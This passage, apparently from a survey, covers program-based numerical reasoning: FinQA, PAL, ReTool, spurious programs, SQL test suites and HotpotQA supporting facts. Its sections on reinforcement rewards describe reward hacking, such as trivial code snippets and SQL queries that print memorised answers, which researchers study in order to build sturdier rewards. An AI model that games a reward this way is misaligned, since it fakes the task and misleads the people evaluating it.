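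A report page can exceed 2,000 tokens, too many for the usual question-answering models of 2021. Chen and colleagues therefore split the work between two models. The *retriever* turns each table row into a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%", scores every sentence for its relevance to the question and passes on the best three. These contain 89.66% of the gold facts. Passing on five would raise that to 93.63%, but longer inputs made the second model perform worse.

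The *generator* reads the question and the retrieved facts and writes the program one token at a time. Each token is a number or row name from the input, an operation or constant from the language, or a reference to an earlier result. The software blocks any token that the grammar doesn't allow at that point, so the generator can't write malformed programs like those T5 and GPT-3.5 wrote for Fermi questions.

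These are the scores on the test questions, in percent:

| Who or what answers | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever, then a model that outputs the number directly | 0.30 | – |
| One model that reads the whole page and writes a program | 21.90 | 20.48 |
| Retriever and generator | 61.24 | 58.86 |
| – on questions with one-step programs | 67.61 | 65.28 |
| – on questions with programs of three or more steps | 22.78 | 21.52 |
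| Generator with the gold facts | 70.00 | 68.76 |
| Crowd workers | 50.68 | 48.17 |
| Finance professionals | 91.16 | 87.49 |

(The paper's introduction gives the best model 65.05%, but its results table and its breakdowns all use 61.24%.)

The direct model scored 0.30% because it had to produce the digits of a quotient such as 9,413 ÷ 20.01 without working it out, which the small models of the time could not do. This result shows that those models needed an executor, but it is weak evidence of what later models can do without one.

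Supplying the gold facts raises execution accuracy by about nine points, so missing facts explain less than a quarter of the failures. In a manual check of 50 errors, Chen and colleagues traced 15% to the retriever. They attribute half of the rest to missing financial knowledge and half to faulty numerical reasoning. One question was what share of a \$1.4 billion credit facility a \$945.5 million part represents. The gold program converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million and divides 945.5 by that, which gives 67.5%. The model's program follows the grammar and runs, but it divides 945.5 by 1,000, the conversion factor, and returns a plausible but wrong 94.6%.

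### Small languages and Python

MathQA's programs are written in its own small language but translate easily into Python, so models can be tested on the same problems in both. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* does this with a model of 137 billion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of the model's many attempts gave the right answer. With four examples in the prompt, the model solved 33.4% of the problems in Python and 16.7% in MathQA's language. After fine-tuning on about 19,000 solutions, it solved 81.2% in Python and 83.8% in MathQA's language. An unfamiliar language is thus a handicap only until the model has seen enough examples. The smallest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly better in MathQA's language even without fine-tuning, so the benefit of Python depends on how well the model has learned it.

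Familiarity may not be the whole explanation. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, had GPT-3.5 translate questions and requests into programs. For the height of the highest point in the largest state, a small language for geography questions requires this:

answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))

The Python version finds the largest state, names it `largest_state`, and looks up the elevation of its high point. It is about twice as long but much easier to follow. On one set of test questions that were longer than the examples in the prompt, switching to Python and adding a description of the available functions raised accuracy from 31.0% to 80.7%.

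Bogin and colleagues conclude that a language's resemblance to general-purpose code matters more than its frequency in training text. Scala, which is much rarer than Python in training text, did about as well, and so did JavaScript, which is more common. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, did worse than these three but better than the small languages. Simplified small languages that looked like ordinary code did almost as well as Python if the prompt described them in detail.

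| Language | What it can express | How it reads | What a pretrained model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathQA | 58 fixed operations in sequence, but no factorisation or higher polynomials | short steps, but readers must trace #0 and #1 back | almost nothing |
| FinQA | arithmetic, comparisons and summaries of table rows | the same, with fewer operations to learn | almost nothing |
| SQL | filtering, combining and summarising tables | clear for simple queries, harder when nested | a good deal |
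| Python | any calculation, including loops and equation solving | variable names can explain each number | most |

Python's wider range makes programs riskier to run and harder to test for equivalence. A FinQA program can at worst return a wrong number, but a Python program can delete files, so developers have to run model-written code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. The symbolic comparison works for FinQA programs because they are short formulas, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary Python programs do the same thing.

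### Leaving the arithmetic to an interpreter

In November 2022, two groups proposed almost the same way of using Python with large language models. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, called their version program-aided language models, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, called theirs program of thoughts. The prompt contains a few questions with Python solutions but no answers. The model writes a program for a new question in the same style, and a Python interpreter runs it. For the school-water question, the program might be:

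```
litres_per_student_per_day = 18
students = 516
litres_per_day = litres_per_student_per_day * students
answer = litres_per_day * 7
```

The interpreter takes over the arithmetic and rejects faulty syntax, but like the Fermi executor it can't check whether the program uses the right quantities and operations. Descriptive variable names don't change this, because the interpreter treats them as arbitrary labels.

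Variable names affect the model's accuracy. When Chen, Ma and colleagues replaced them with a, b and c in the prompt's examples, the score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Asking for a single equation instead of several steps lowered it to 45.8%.

The Fermi experiments with T5 did not show how much of the benefit comes from the interpreter and how much from writing out steps. Gao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex solved 19.7% of the problems when it answered directly, 65.6% when it reasoned in prose (known as chain of thought), and 72.0% when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run. When it wrote programs but had to work out the result itself, it solved only 23.2%. It probably did worse this way than in prose because prose records intermediate results, as in "2 × 3 = 6", while a line of code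 such as `bought_balls = 2 * 3` leaves the value to be calculated later.

On small numbers, programs with an interpreter beat prose by only about six points. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of the test by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy dropped to 23.1% for prose reasoning and 61.2% for programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose solutions for the easy and hard versions were nearly identical, so the errors usually came from the arithmetic rather than the plan.

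The pattern is similar for company accounts, which are full of large numbers. On FinQA, Codex scored 25.6% with direct answers, 40.4% with prose reasoning and 64.5% with programs. Prose reasoning added about 15 points, and switching to programs added another 24. GPT-4 scored 58.2% with prose and 74.0% with programs. *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan, 2023) reports that GPT-3 answered about 5% of questions from the full report, 20% from retrieved facts, and 50% when it also wrote a program for a calculator. Each of those figures is based on only 20 test questions, but they show the same pattern.

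When an interpreter does the arithmetic, the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 answers scored as wrong on TAT-QA, another financial dataset. In 47% the program used a wrong value, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were. They judged the other 5% to be correct. So 62% involved a wrong value, which annotated supporting facts can expose.

### Training models to run code as they reason

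Fine-tuning on programs can improve on prompting, which relies on what a model already knows, but it needs many programs, so developers now have models write them. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,729 questions in 12 fields from chemistry to finance, most with executable solutions. For several fields, the researchers asked a model to write the code, ran it and kept only solutions that reproduced the known answer. In medicine, 1,117 of 1,192 programs ran, but only 916 of those gave a matching answer. The other 18% of working programs were wrong or at least failed the comparison. For computational biology, another model checked that the code didn't just contain the answer, since a program that prints a memorised number would pass any test of its output.

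Huang and colleagues also generate new questions together with code, and use the code's output as the reference answer for training other models. These questions have no independent answer, so if a program runs but doesn't correctly represent its question, training would penalise models that solve the question correctly.

Reinforcement learning removes the need for a gold program. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to mix prose with code. Whenever the model finishes a block of code, generation pauses while a sandbox runs it. The output or error message is added to the text, and the model continues from there, so it can correct a failed program or use the result to plan the next calculation.

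The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise. Feng and colleagues gave no reward for code that runs, to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. A model rewarded for working code could add trivial snippets that always run. They also excluded the sandbox's output from the training objective, because the model didn't write those tokens and training on them would teach it to imitate an interpreter rather than to use one. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) describes the same exclusion for a model that calls a calculator. Its examples for the fine-tuning that precedes this training come from an existing set of worked solutions, some of which contain calculation errors. Software finds an error, inserts a calculator call with the correct result, and has a model continue from there.

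Before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on worked solutions in which code had replaced the manual calculations. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) puts the size of that set at only 2,000 problems. The results on AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, were:

| Training | Uses code | Score |
|---|---|---|
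| None | no | 26.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | yes | 40.9% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 1,080 steps | no | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 400 steps | yes | 67.0% |

The competition has 30 questions, so the 27-point advantage over text-only training is about eight questions, averaged over 32 runs. By the end of training, the model used code in nearly 98% of its responses, wrote programs about five times as long as before, and needed 40% fewer tokens per response. This is still answer-only supervision, because the executor only helps the model calculate and nobody scores the programs.

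### Financial questions since FinQA

*A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes the winning entry in a FinQA competition, which let three small fine-tuned models vote and reached 71.93% execution accuracy and 67.03% program accuracy on a private test set. The execution accuracy is close to GPT-4's 74.0% on the public test, but that figure may be too high, since GPT-4 scored 69.38% when *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) repeated the experiment. The two GPT-4 scores differ by 53 of the 1,147 test questions, about twice the gap between execution and program accuracy for the best model of 2021.

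More recent systems focus on finding the facts. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* combines program writing with a retriever trained on financial text and reports an 8.98% gain in execution accuracy on FinQA over the best competing system, which used general-purpose retrieval.

Program accuracy has become harder to report since models switched to Python. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* reports only execution accuracy. It has no results on the official test set of ConvFinQA, a successor to FinQA in which questions form a conversation, because that test set accepts programs only in the dataset's own format.

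*FormaFin* (November 2026) restores the stricter measure by having the model write logical formulas instead of Python. The questions ask, for example, whether a company is within its financial limits and how much headroom it has left. A solver, software that reasons about formulas, can work out the answer and prove whether a formula is equivalent to the reference. As with GPT-3.5 on Fermi problems, the model before training did worse using the formal language (53.2%) than answering directly from the documents, and 61 of its formulas were unusable. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's formulas raised the score to 85.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 95%, whether the reward required a formula to pass every test (95.0%) or gave partial credit (94.8%).

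*Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained to read share-price charts. Its reward gives most weight to the answer (0.55) and smaller weights to code that runs (0.15) and runs efficiently (0.10). The trained model answered 53.2% of the test questions correctly. GPT-5.6 also checked whether each response was grounded in the chart. Only 43.1% were both correct and grounded, so about a fifth of the correct answers lacked adequate support.

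## Wrong programs that give the right answer

A spurious program returns the right result from a calculation that doesn't answer the question, so running it is a poor check of reasoning. Chen and colleagues give an example from their FinQA model. The model had to calculate the percentage change from 2009 to 2010 in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares (shares granted to employees who don't fully own them yet). A table in the company's report lists 762 such shares in May 2009 and 713 a year later, with an average value of 42 per share in both years.

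- Gold program: multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)
- Model's program: subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)

The gold program calculates the total value in each year, 32,004 and 29,946, and divides the fall of 2,058 by the earlier value to get −6.4%. The model's program doesn't use the price. It calculates the change in the number of shares, −49 ÷ 762, which is also −6.4%. If the price in 2010 had been 45, the shares would have been worth 32,085, and the gold program would have returned about +0.3%, while the model's program would still have returned −6.4%.

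One input therefore can't distinguish the two programs. Changing the share counts wouldn't help, because a price that stays the same across the years cancels out. As in the school-water example, the test has to vary the right quantity, which here is the price in one of the years.

Other checks may miss the error too. The model took numbers from both rows that contain the gold facts, so comparing supporting facts doesn't reveal the error. Program accuracy replaces numbers with symbols, so the result depends on whether the two 42s share a symbol. If they do, the price cancels and the programs count as equivalent. An analyst who noticed that the price hadn't changed could write the shorter program on purpose, and the program doesn't show whether the model took the unchanged price into account.

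### How training on answers favours spurious programs

Many datasets supply answers but no programs, because people who can't write programs can still answer questions. The program is then a hidden variable, and training maximises the total probability of all programs that return the right answer:

p(a | q) = Σ p(z | q) · 1[run(z) = a]

The sum runs over every possible program z, and the last factor is 1 if z returns the answer a and 0 otherwise. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) found an average of at least 1,600 programs per training example that reached the right result, and almost all of them were spurious.

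In one example, the instruction is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program identifies him by his hat and her by her shirt, and is six tokens long. A spurious four-token program moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce the same line-up. If an untrained model chose among ten equally likely tokens at each step, it would be 100 times as likely to generate the shorter program as the longer one.

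Training then widens the gap. To raise log p(a | q), each update pushes up every matching program in proportion to its share of the matching probability:

weight(z) = p(z | q) / (total probability of all programs that return a)

A spurious program that is 100 times as likely as the correct one gets about 99% of the weight in the training update, although both earn the same reward. The table shows two such programs in a simplified model in which every program has its own adjustable score, the step size is 1, and all other programs give wrong answers. The last two columns show the results when both programs get equal weight instead.

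| Updates | Spurious, usual weights | Correct, usual weights | Spurious, equal weights | Correct, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.0099% | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.0055% | 9.5% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 83% | 0.0018% | 33% | 0.97% |

With the usual weights, the correct program loses probability from the start. Its small upward update can't offset the spurious program's growth, because all the probabilities must add up to one. As the spurious program's probability approaches 100%, the model returns the right answer almost every time, so it learns little more from the example.

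The problem is worse in practice because real systems can't sum over all possible programs. They sample programs from the model or use beam search, which builds programs token by token and keeps only the most likely partial programs at each step. If the search never finds a correct program, training does not directly raise that program's probability.

In an example from Guu and colleagues, the instruction is about a man in a purple shirt and red hat, but standard training with beam search put 88.7% of the probability on a program that moves the second person to position 2. On new instructions, the model's programs identified people only by their position in the line, never by their clothes.

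Picking a random continuation 15% of the time during the search for programs raised accuracy on sequences of five instructions about people from 20.1% to 33.5%. Giving equal weight to all programs that produced the right answer raised it further to 42.4%. But equal weights lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5% on instructions for rearranging tangram figures.

Answer-only training can still work because a model learns from many examples. The correct reading of "yellow hat" is the same in every sentence that contains the phrase, while the spurious programs follow no consistent pattern, so their effects may partly cancel out.

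### Testing each program on several inputs

Lucky matches are most common when there are few possible answers. CNLVR, a visual-reasoning dataset, asks whether a sentence such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall" is true of an image, so a program that answers at random is right half the time. The dataset pairs each sentence with four images. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) rewarded a program only if it was right for all four, which cut the chance of a lucky match from 1/2 to 1/16.

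The best model classified 85.7% of the development images correctly and was right on all four images for 67.4% of sentences. Rewarding each image separately instead of jointly lowered these figures to 58.2% and 11.2%. Always answering "true" classifies 55.3% of images correctly, so the model trained with separate rewards had learned very little.

The figure of 1/16 applies to programs unrelated to the sentence. A nearly right program is more likely to give the right answers. For example, "exactly two" and "at least two" give different results only on images that contain three or more of the objects.

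Most datasets have only one input per question, so researchers have to create more inputs. In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) altered Wikipedia tables by shuffling or resampling the cells within each column, then asked crowd workers to answer the same questions using the altered tables.

One question is where an athlete last finished first, and the answer is Thailand. A spurious program picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which was also in Thailand because the race there was a relay. In an altered table, the athlete last finished first in China, but the first-place finish with the longest time was in Germany, so the spurious program gives the wrong answer.

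Each question had about 25,000 matching programs, too many to inspect, but many of them behaved identically. Pasupat and Liang ran all of them on 30 altered tables and grouped those that gave the same answers on every table, which left about 1,237 groups. They then chose the five tables whose answers would split the groups most finely and sent only those to the workers. The workers' answers eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs, and error-free answers would have eliminated 98.3%.

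Human answers also introduce mistakes. In 9% of the examples, the workers' answers eliminated the correct programs, and in 11.3% they eliminated every program. Some altered tables made no sense, such as those in which people died before they were born. Tolerating one disagreement reduced the share of examples that lost every program to 3%, but it removed only 78% of the spurious programs.

### Comparing programs with one another

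Two later methods avoid collecting new answers. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) relies on the idea that a phrase should mean the same thing in different sentences. For example, two CNLVR sentences might be "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "Two boxes contain a yellow object above a black object." The parts of their programs for the shared phrase should match.

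Gupta and colleagues therefore add a consistency term C to the usual reward for a program z of sentence x, given a related sentence x′:

C = Σ p(z′ | x′) · F1(z, z′)

The sum covers the programs z′ that the model's search finds for x′ and that return the right answers, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. F1 measures the overlap between the parts of z and z′ that the model links to the shared phrase.

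The reward can work only if the programming language expresses a phrase the same way in every context. The existing language often didn't, so Gupta and colleagues redesigned it. On the public test set, the redesign raised the share of sentences that the model got right on all four images from 61.3% to 69.6%, and the consistency reward added only 1.4 points. A model that consistently misinterpreted a phrase would also receive the reward.

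Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, use a majority vote instead. They take all the programs that match the known answers for a sentence and run them on about 80 images from similar sentences. The right answers for these images are unknown, so they use the most common result on each image and drop from training any program that agrees with it on fewer than 80% of the images. This raised the share of test sentences answered correctly for all four images from 74.0% to 75.2%. In the same set-up, the consistency reward of Gupta and colleagues didn't help.

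In a hand-labelled sample of 30 sentences, 99.5% of the programs that the vote removed were spurious, but the vote removed only 40% of all the spurious programs. Requiring full agreement removed 82% of them, but the trained model did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that a strict filter discards too many good programs early in training, when the model has found few of them.

The vote also fails when most of the programs share a mistake. For "There are 2 black blocks", programs meaning "at least two black blocks" and "there is an object in a box" both got the top score. The program meaning "exactly two", which Lee and colleagues consider correct, fell below the threshold. Goldman and colleagues had listed "exactly" as the wrong reading of such sentences. More images would not settle which reading is correct, because somebody has to decide what the sentence means.

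### Test databases for SQL

Database queries are easier to test because most SQL datasets include a gold query. Running it on a new database gives the right answer without further annotation. A query is correct if it returns the same result as the gold query on every possible database, but no general method can decide whether it does.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, approximate it with a small set of databases for each gold query:

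1. Make slightly altered copies of the gold query, each with one change, such as a different number or comparison or a missing condition. There are 94 of these on average.
2. Fill up to 1,000 databases with random values, including values close to those in the gold query.
3. Keep a database only if it separates the gold query from an altered copy that no earlier database has caught.

If the gold query selects people aged 34 or over, one altered copy selects people *over* 34, so the set must include a database with somebody aged exactly 34 to tell the two apart. The procedure keeps an average of 42 databases per query. Together they distinguish more than 99% of the altered copies from the gold query, compared with 95% for the original database alone.

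Zhong and colleagues applied this method to 21 systems on Spider, a standard benchmark. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries passed on the original database but failed on the larger set of databases. For the hardest questions, the average was 11.0%. The method can reject reasonable queries. In a random database of basketball results, the team with more points may not be listed as the winner, so two queries that agree on every real game can give different results.

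Random databases can miss rare differences between queries. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a solver to search for a small database on which the two queries disagree. If one exists within the size limit, the solver can construct it. Checking queries this way lowered the measured accuracy of ten systems on BIRD, another common benchmark, by 11.3% to 14.2%.

The gold query was often the faulty one, so part of that drop does not reflect wrong answers. One question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level. The gold query is meant to exclude two codes for normal results, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the text after OR as false, so patients with the code "+-" are still included. All ten systems wrote queries that are not equivalent to the gold query, but the problem did not show up on the original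 database because the youngest patient was the same either way.

### False rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for SQL usually rewards a query if its result matches the gold query's result on one database. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, report that such rewards have an average false-positive rate of 32.8%. They also had experts check 2,500 BIRD training examples, which led to corrections in 52% of the gold queries.

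Training on the corrected examples instead of the original data raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by 11% to 16%. Correcting the data still left another model, Kimi-K2.6, 3 to 4 points below the human level of about 93%. Zhu and colleagues closed that gap by adding an equivalence check to the reward and a bonus for using the background knowledge supplied with a question. The models and comparisons differ, but incorrect gold queries seem to have hurt accuracy more than wrong queries that happened to return the right answer.

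Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, tested a stricter reward. One question was how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025. Their model counted orders instead of customers, which gave the right answer of 10 because each buyer had placed one order. In an altered copy of the database, where some customers had ordered several times, the same query returned 15 instead of the correct 12.

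They wrote 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,839 deliberate hacks, such as queries that simply print a memorised answer. They then compared a reward that uses one database with a reward that also requires a match on hidden, altered copies, usually two:

| Queries that earn full reward | One database | With hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic bugs | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Deliberate hacks | 54.1% | 1.9% |
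| Correct queries | 100% | 100% |

Checking queries against a single larger database, with as many customers as the original and two copies combined, missed only 7.8% of the bugs but rewarded every query that printed a memorised answer. More data makes accidental matches rarer, but stopping hacks requires testing on a database that the model hasn't seen.

The stricter reward did not produce a better model. Across three training runs, models trained on the single-database reward got 11.7% of answers right on all five test databases, compared with 8.4% for models trained on a version of the stricter reward that gave partial credit. The difference changed sign between runs, so it may be noise. Rai and colleagues point out that the two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of the model's attempts, so the stricter one gave the model little extra to learn from. Their model was also small, with 3.35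 billion parameters. The result might be different for a stronger model that makes subtler mistakes, or for one that learns to exploit the reward.

Testing a query on more databases cannot reveal an error that never changes the output. *Reward Blindness* (2026) gives the example of unnecessarily slow ways of combining tables, which it finds in 5.1% to 11.9% of queries. For many users, this is a problem of efficiency rather than correctness.

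### What a gold program adds

Several of these tests are possible only with a gold program. If the share price changes to 45, the test needs the new right answer, +0.3%, which the gold program calculates automatically. Pasupat and Liang had no gold programs for most of their questions, so they had to pay people for new answers. Lee and colleagues had to rely on a vote.

Gold programs also help a model past the early stage of training, when spurious programs can gain an advantage. Goldman and colleagues wrote programs for 106 sentence patterns, such as "There are exactly [number] [colour] [shape]s touching the wall", and filled in the blanks to generate 6,158 training examples. Training on answers alone, without these patterns, gave an accuracy of 53.2%, slightly worse than always answering "true". That training already used the random search of Guu and colleagues and required programs to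 match the answers for all four images. With the patterns, accuracy was 85.7%, although part of the gain came from using them to share promising programs between similar sentences.

But the gold program is only one of many correct ones. Pasupat and Liang found an average of about 3,000 programs per question that behaved like the correct one on all their altered tables. Developers can therefore compare both a model's program and its result with the gold versions, and have people review the cases where the two checks disagree. This review can also reveal faulty gold programs.

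Even a perfect match with the gold program doesn't show where a model's numbers came from. In the share-value question, a model could mistakenly use the 2009 price for both years and still write multiply(713, 42), as the gold program does. FinQA's supporting facts wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because they identify whole table rows, and the model needs both rows for the share counts. Catching it would require annotations that record which cell each number came from.

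## Marking supporting facts, and models that find them without combining them

HotpotQA, the source of the Mother Love Bone question, made supporting facts standard for questions about text. *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) describes it as one of the first multi-hop datasets with a public leaderboard that scores explanations as well as answers. The survey lists 17 datasets with annotated explanations. Fifteen provide facts or other explanatory text, and two provide a sequence of operations. None of them provides both, but the Fermi dataset did a year later.

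### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang and colleagues collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers. Early trials showed that it's hard to write a good multi-hop question about most arbitrary sets of paragraphs, so they gave workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs connected by a hyperlink. The article at the end of the link usually describes the *bridge entity*, which connects the two paragraphs. In "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. The article on Radiohead identifies him, and his own article gives his date of birth. Yang and colleagues hand-picked the linked pages, because links to countries or to technical subjects such as internet protocols rarely led to good questions.

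About a quarter of the tasks asked workers to compare two entities of the same kind instead. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is a poor question because a reader who sees only the Iron Maiden article can answer it, whereas answering "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

According to *Bactrainus* (2025), 4,990 of the 7,405 development questions have two marked supporting sentences, 1,774 have three, and 641 have four or more.

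Yang and colleagues put the easier questions in the training set, including 18,089 mostly single-hop questions and 56,814 that their own model answered correctly and confidently. They drew the test questions from the harder ones that remained. In a sample of 100 development and test questions, they judged that only about 6% could be answered from one of the two paragraphs.

### Training on the marked sentences

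The model of Yang and colleagues reads a question with ten paragraphs and has two outputs. One selects the answer from the text. The other is a classifier that gives each sentence i a probability pᵢ of being a supporting fact, based on the network's output at the sentence's first and last positions. The label yᵢ is 1 if the worker marked the sentence and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the usual loss for the answer plus a loss for the sentences:

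L = L_answer − Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A marked sentence adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. The supporting-fact and answer outputs share the lower layers of the network, so learning to recognise supporting facts can also improve the answers.

The next table shows how much it helped. Answer F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the gold answer, so "Barack Obama" scores 0.8 if the gold answer is "President Barack Obama". The table gives F1 as a percentage.

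| Set-up | Answer F1 |
|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs, trained on answers only | 56.19 |
| Ten paragraphs, trained on answers and marked sentences | 58.28 |
| Only the two gold paragraphs as input | 63.58 |
| Only the marked sentences as input | 66.98 |

Training on the marked sentences added about two points, while giving the model only those sentences added almost eleven. The trained model still struggled to find the evidence among ten paragraphs, and Yang and colleagues conclude that their way of using the labels is probably far from the best.

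The eleven points also overstate what better fact selection could achieve, because removing the other sentences removes most of the wrong answers the model might have picked, which would help even a model that guesses. Even with perfect evidence, the model fell 33 points short of a full score, so much of the difficulty lay in reading the facts rather than finding them. That difficulty has since shrunk. *Bactrainus* reports an answer F1 of 82 to 84 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, whether a question has two marked sentences or more than three.

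Since marking facts is expensive, some researchers train models to select them from the answers alone. In *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023) treat the choice of documents and sentences as a hidden variable, just as answer-only training treats the program. They train on the most promising choices, and report that the method selects facts more accurately than earlier methods that don't need fact labels, with similar accuracy on the answers. But like training with hidden programs, it can reward a choice that only helps the model guess.

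### Scoring the answer and the facts together

HotpotQA's joint F1 gives a high score only if both the answer and the facts are right. For each question, it multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the facts, does the same for recall, and combines the two products:

P = P_answer × P_facts

R = R_answer × R_facts

joint F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Mother Love Bone question has five gold facts. Suppose a model gives the right answer, Malfunkshun, and names three sentences as its evidence:

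- Malfunkshun's singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, died in 1990.
- Wood died just before the planned release of "Apple".
- The album came out a few months later.

The first two are gold facts and the third isn't. The answer has a precision and recall of 1, while the facts have a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/5. Joint F1 is therefore 2 × (2/3) × (2/5) / (2/3 + 2/5) = 0.5. If the answer had been completely wrong, joint F1 would have been 0, however good the facts were.

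The score can also be low when the evidence is good. If a model replaced the sentence about the album's eventual release with the one that names Malfunkshun as the band behind *Return to Olympus*, all three of its sentences would be gold facts, and together they would arguably settle the question. But joint F1 would be only 0.75, because the worker also marked two others: one that introduces Mother Love Bone as a band and one that calls Wood its frontman.

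People also disagree about such choices. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions, and compared the original worker's responses with the closest of the new ones. The answers had an F1 of 91.4, but the joint F1 was 82.6. The answer and the full set of facts both matched exactly for only 52.3% of the questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing the facts is more subjective than answering.

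Researchers still use the joint score. In *XHotpotQA* (2026), a multilingual version of the task, the best system scores 51.6 for answers and 40.5 jointly. *XHotpotQA* proposes that future versions accept alternative chains of facts approved by a reviewer, because a system may find a valid one.

Yang and colleagues' model had F1 scores of 58.3 for answers, 66.7 for supporting facts and 40.9 for the two jointly on the development questions. If success on answers and facts were unrelated, the joint score would be roughly the product of the other two, 38.9. The actual score is only slightly higher, which suggests that the model was not much better at answering questions when it had found the right facts.

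Yang and colleagues also tested the model without supplying the right paragraphs, so it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Joint F1 fell to 17.7. Answer F1 on questions with a bridge entity dropped from 59.1 to 30.4, because the question doesn't name the bridge entity and a simple keyword search often misses its article. Comparison questions usually name both entities, and their answer F1 fell only from 55.1 to 50.7.

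### Right answers from separate halves of the evidence

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* that a model can get both the answer and the supporting facts right without connecting the facts, which they call disconnected reasoning. A high joint score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model used the evidence it found.

In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. The model is meant to find in one paragraph that the Cold War started in 1947, and then look for a country that became independent that year, which is India. But if only one paragraph mentions a country becoming independent, a model can pick India without using the year. It can also mark the Cold War paragraph as a supporting fact because the question mentions the Cold War, and it would then get full marks for both its answer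 and its supporting facts.

To measure how much of a model's score might come from such shortcuts, Trivedi and colleagues run it on each half of the evidence separately:

1. Split the supporting facts into two groups.
2. Remove the first group from the input and run the model, then put it back, remove the second group and run the model again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident in, and combine the facts it named in the two runs.
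4. Score the merged result in the usual way. The disconnected score for each question is the lower of this score and the model's score on the full input.

In the Cold War example, suppose the model answers "India" with confidence 0.8 when the Cold War paragraph is missing, and "Korea" with confidence 0.3 when the India paragraph is missing. The merged answer is "India". If the model identified the remaining gold paragraph each time, the merged facts are also right, although the model never saw both paragraphs together.

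Two supporting facts can be split into two groups in only one way, but n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 15 for the five facts about Mother Love Bone. The test uses the split on which the model does best. For HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues treated each gold paragraph as one fact because they found the sentence labels too noisy for this purpose.

XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA and lost only 17.5 points when given the halves separately. The much simpler model of Yang and colleagues lost about the same amount. On the combined score for answers and paragraphs, XLNet led the simpler model by 14 points, but only 3 of those depended on having the facts together. By this measure, most of the apparent progress on multi-hop questions came from answering them better without connecting the facts.

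Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet directly on the halves to measure how well a model could score with disconnected reasoning alone. It scored 59.8 for answers, 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences. Disconnected reasoning worked even better for selecting facts than for answering, so a high fact-selection score is weak evidence that a model combined the facts.

To check the test, they trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect facts. Its score hardly changed when it was given the halves separately, as expected if the test works.

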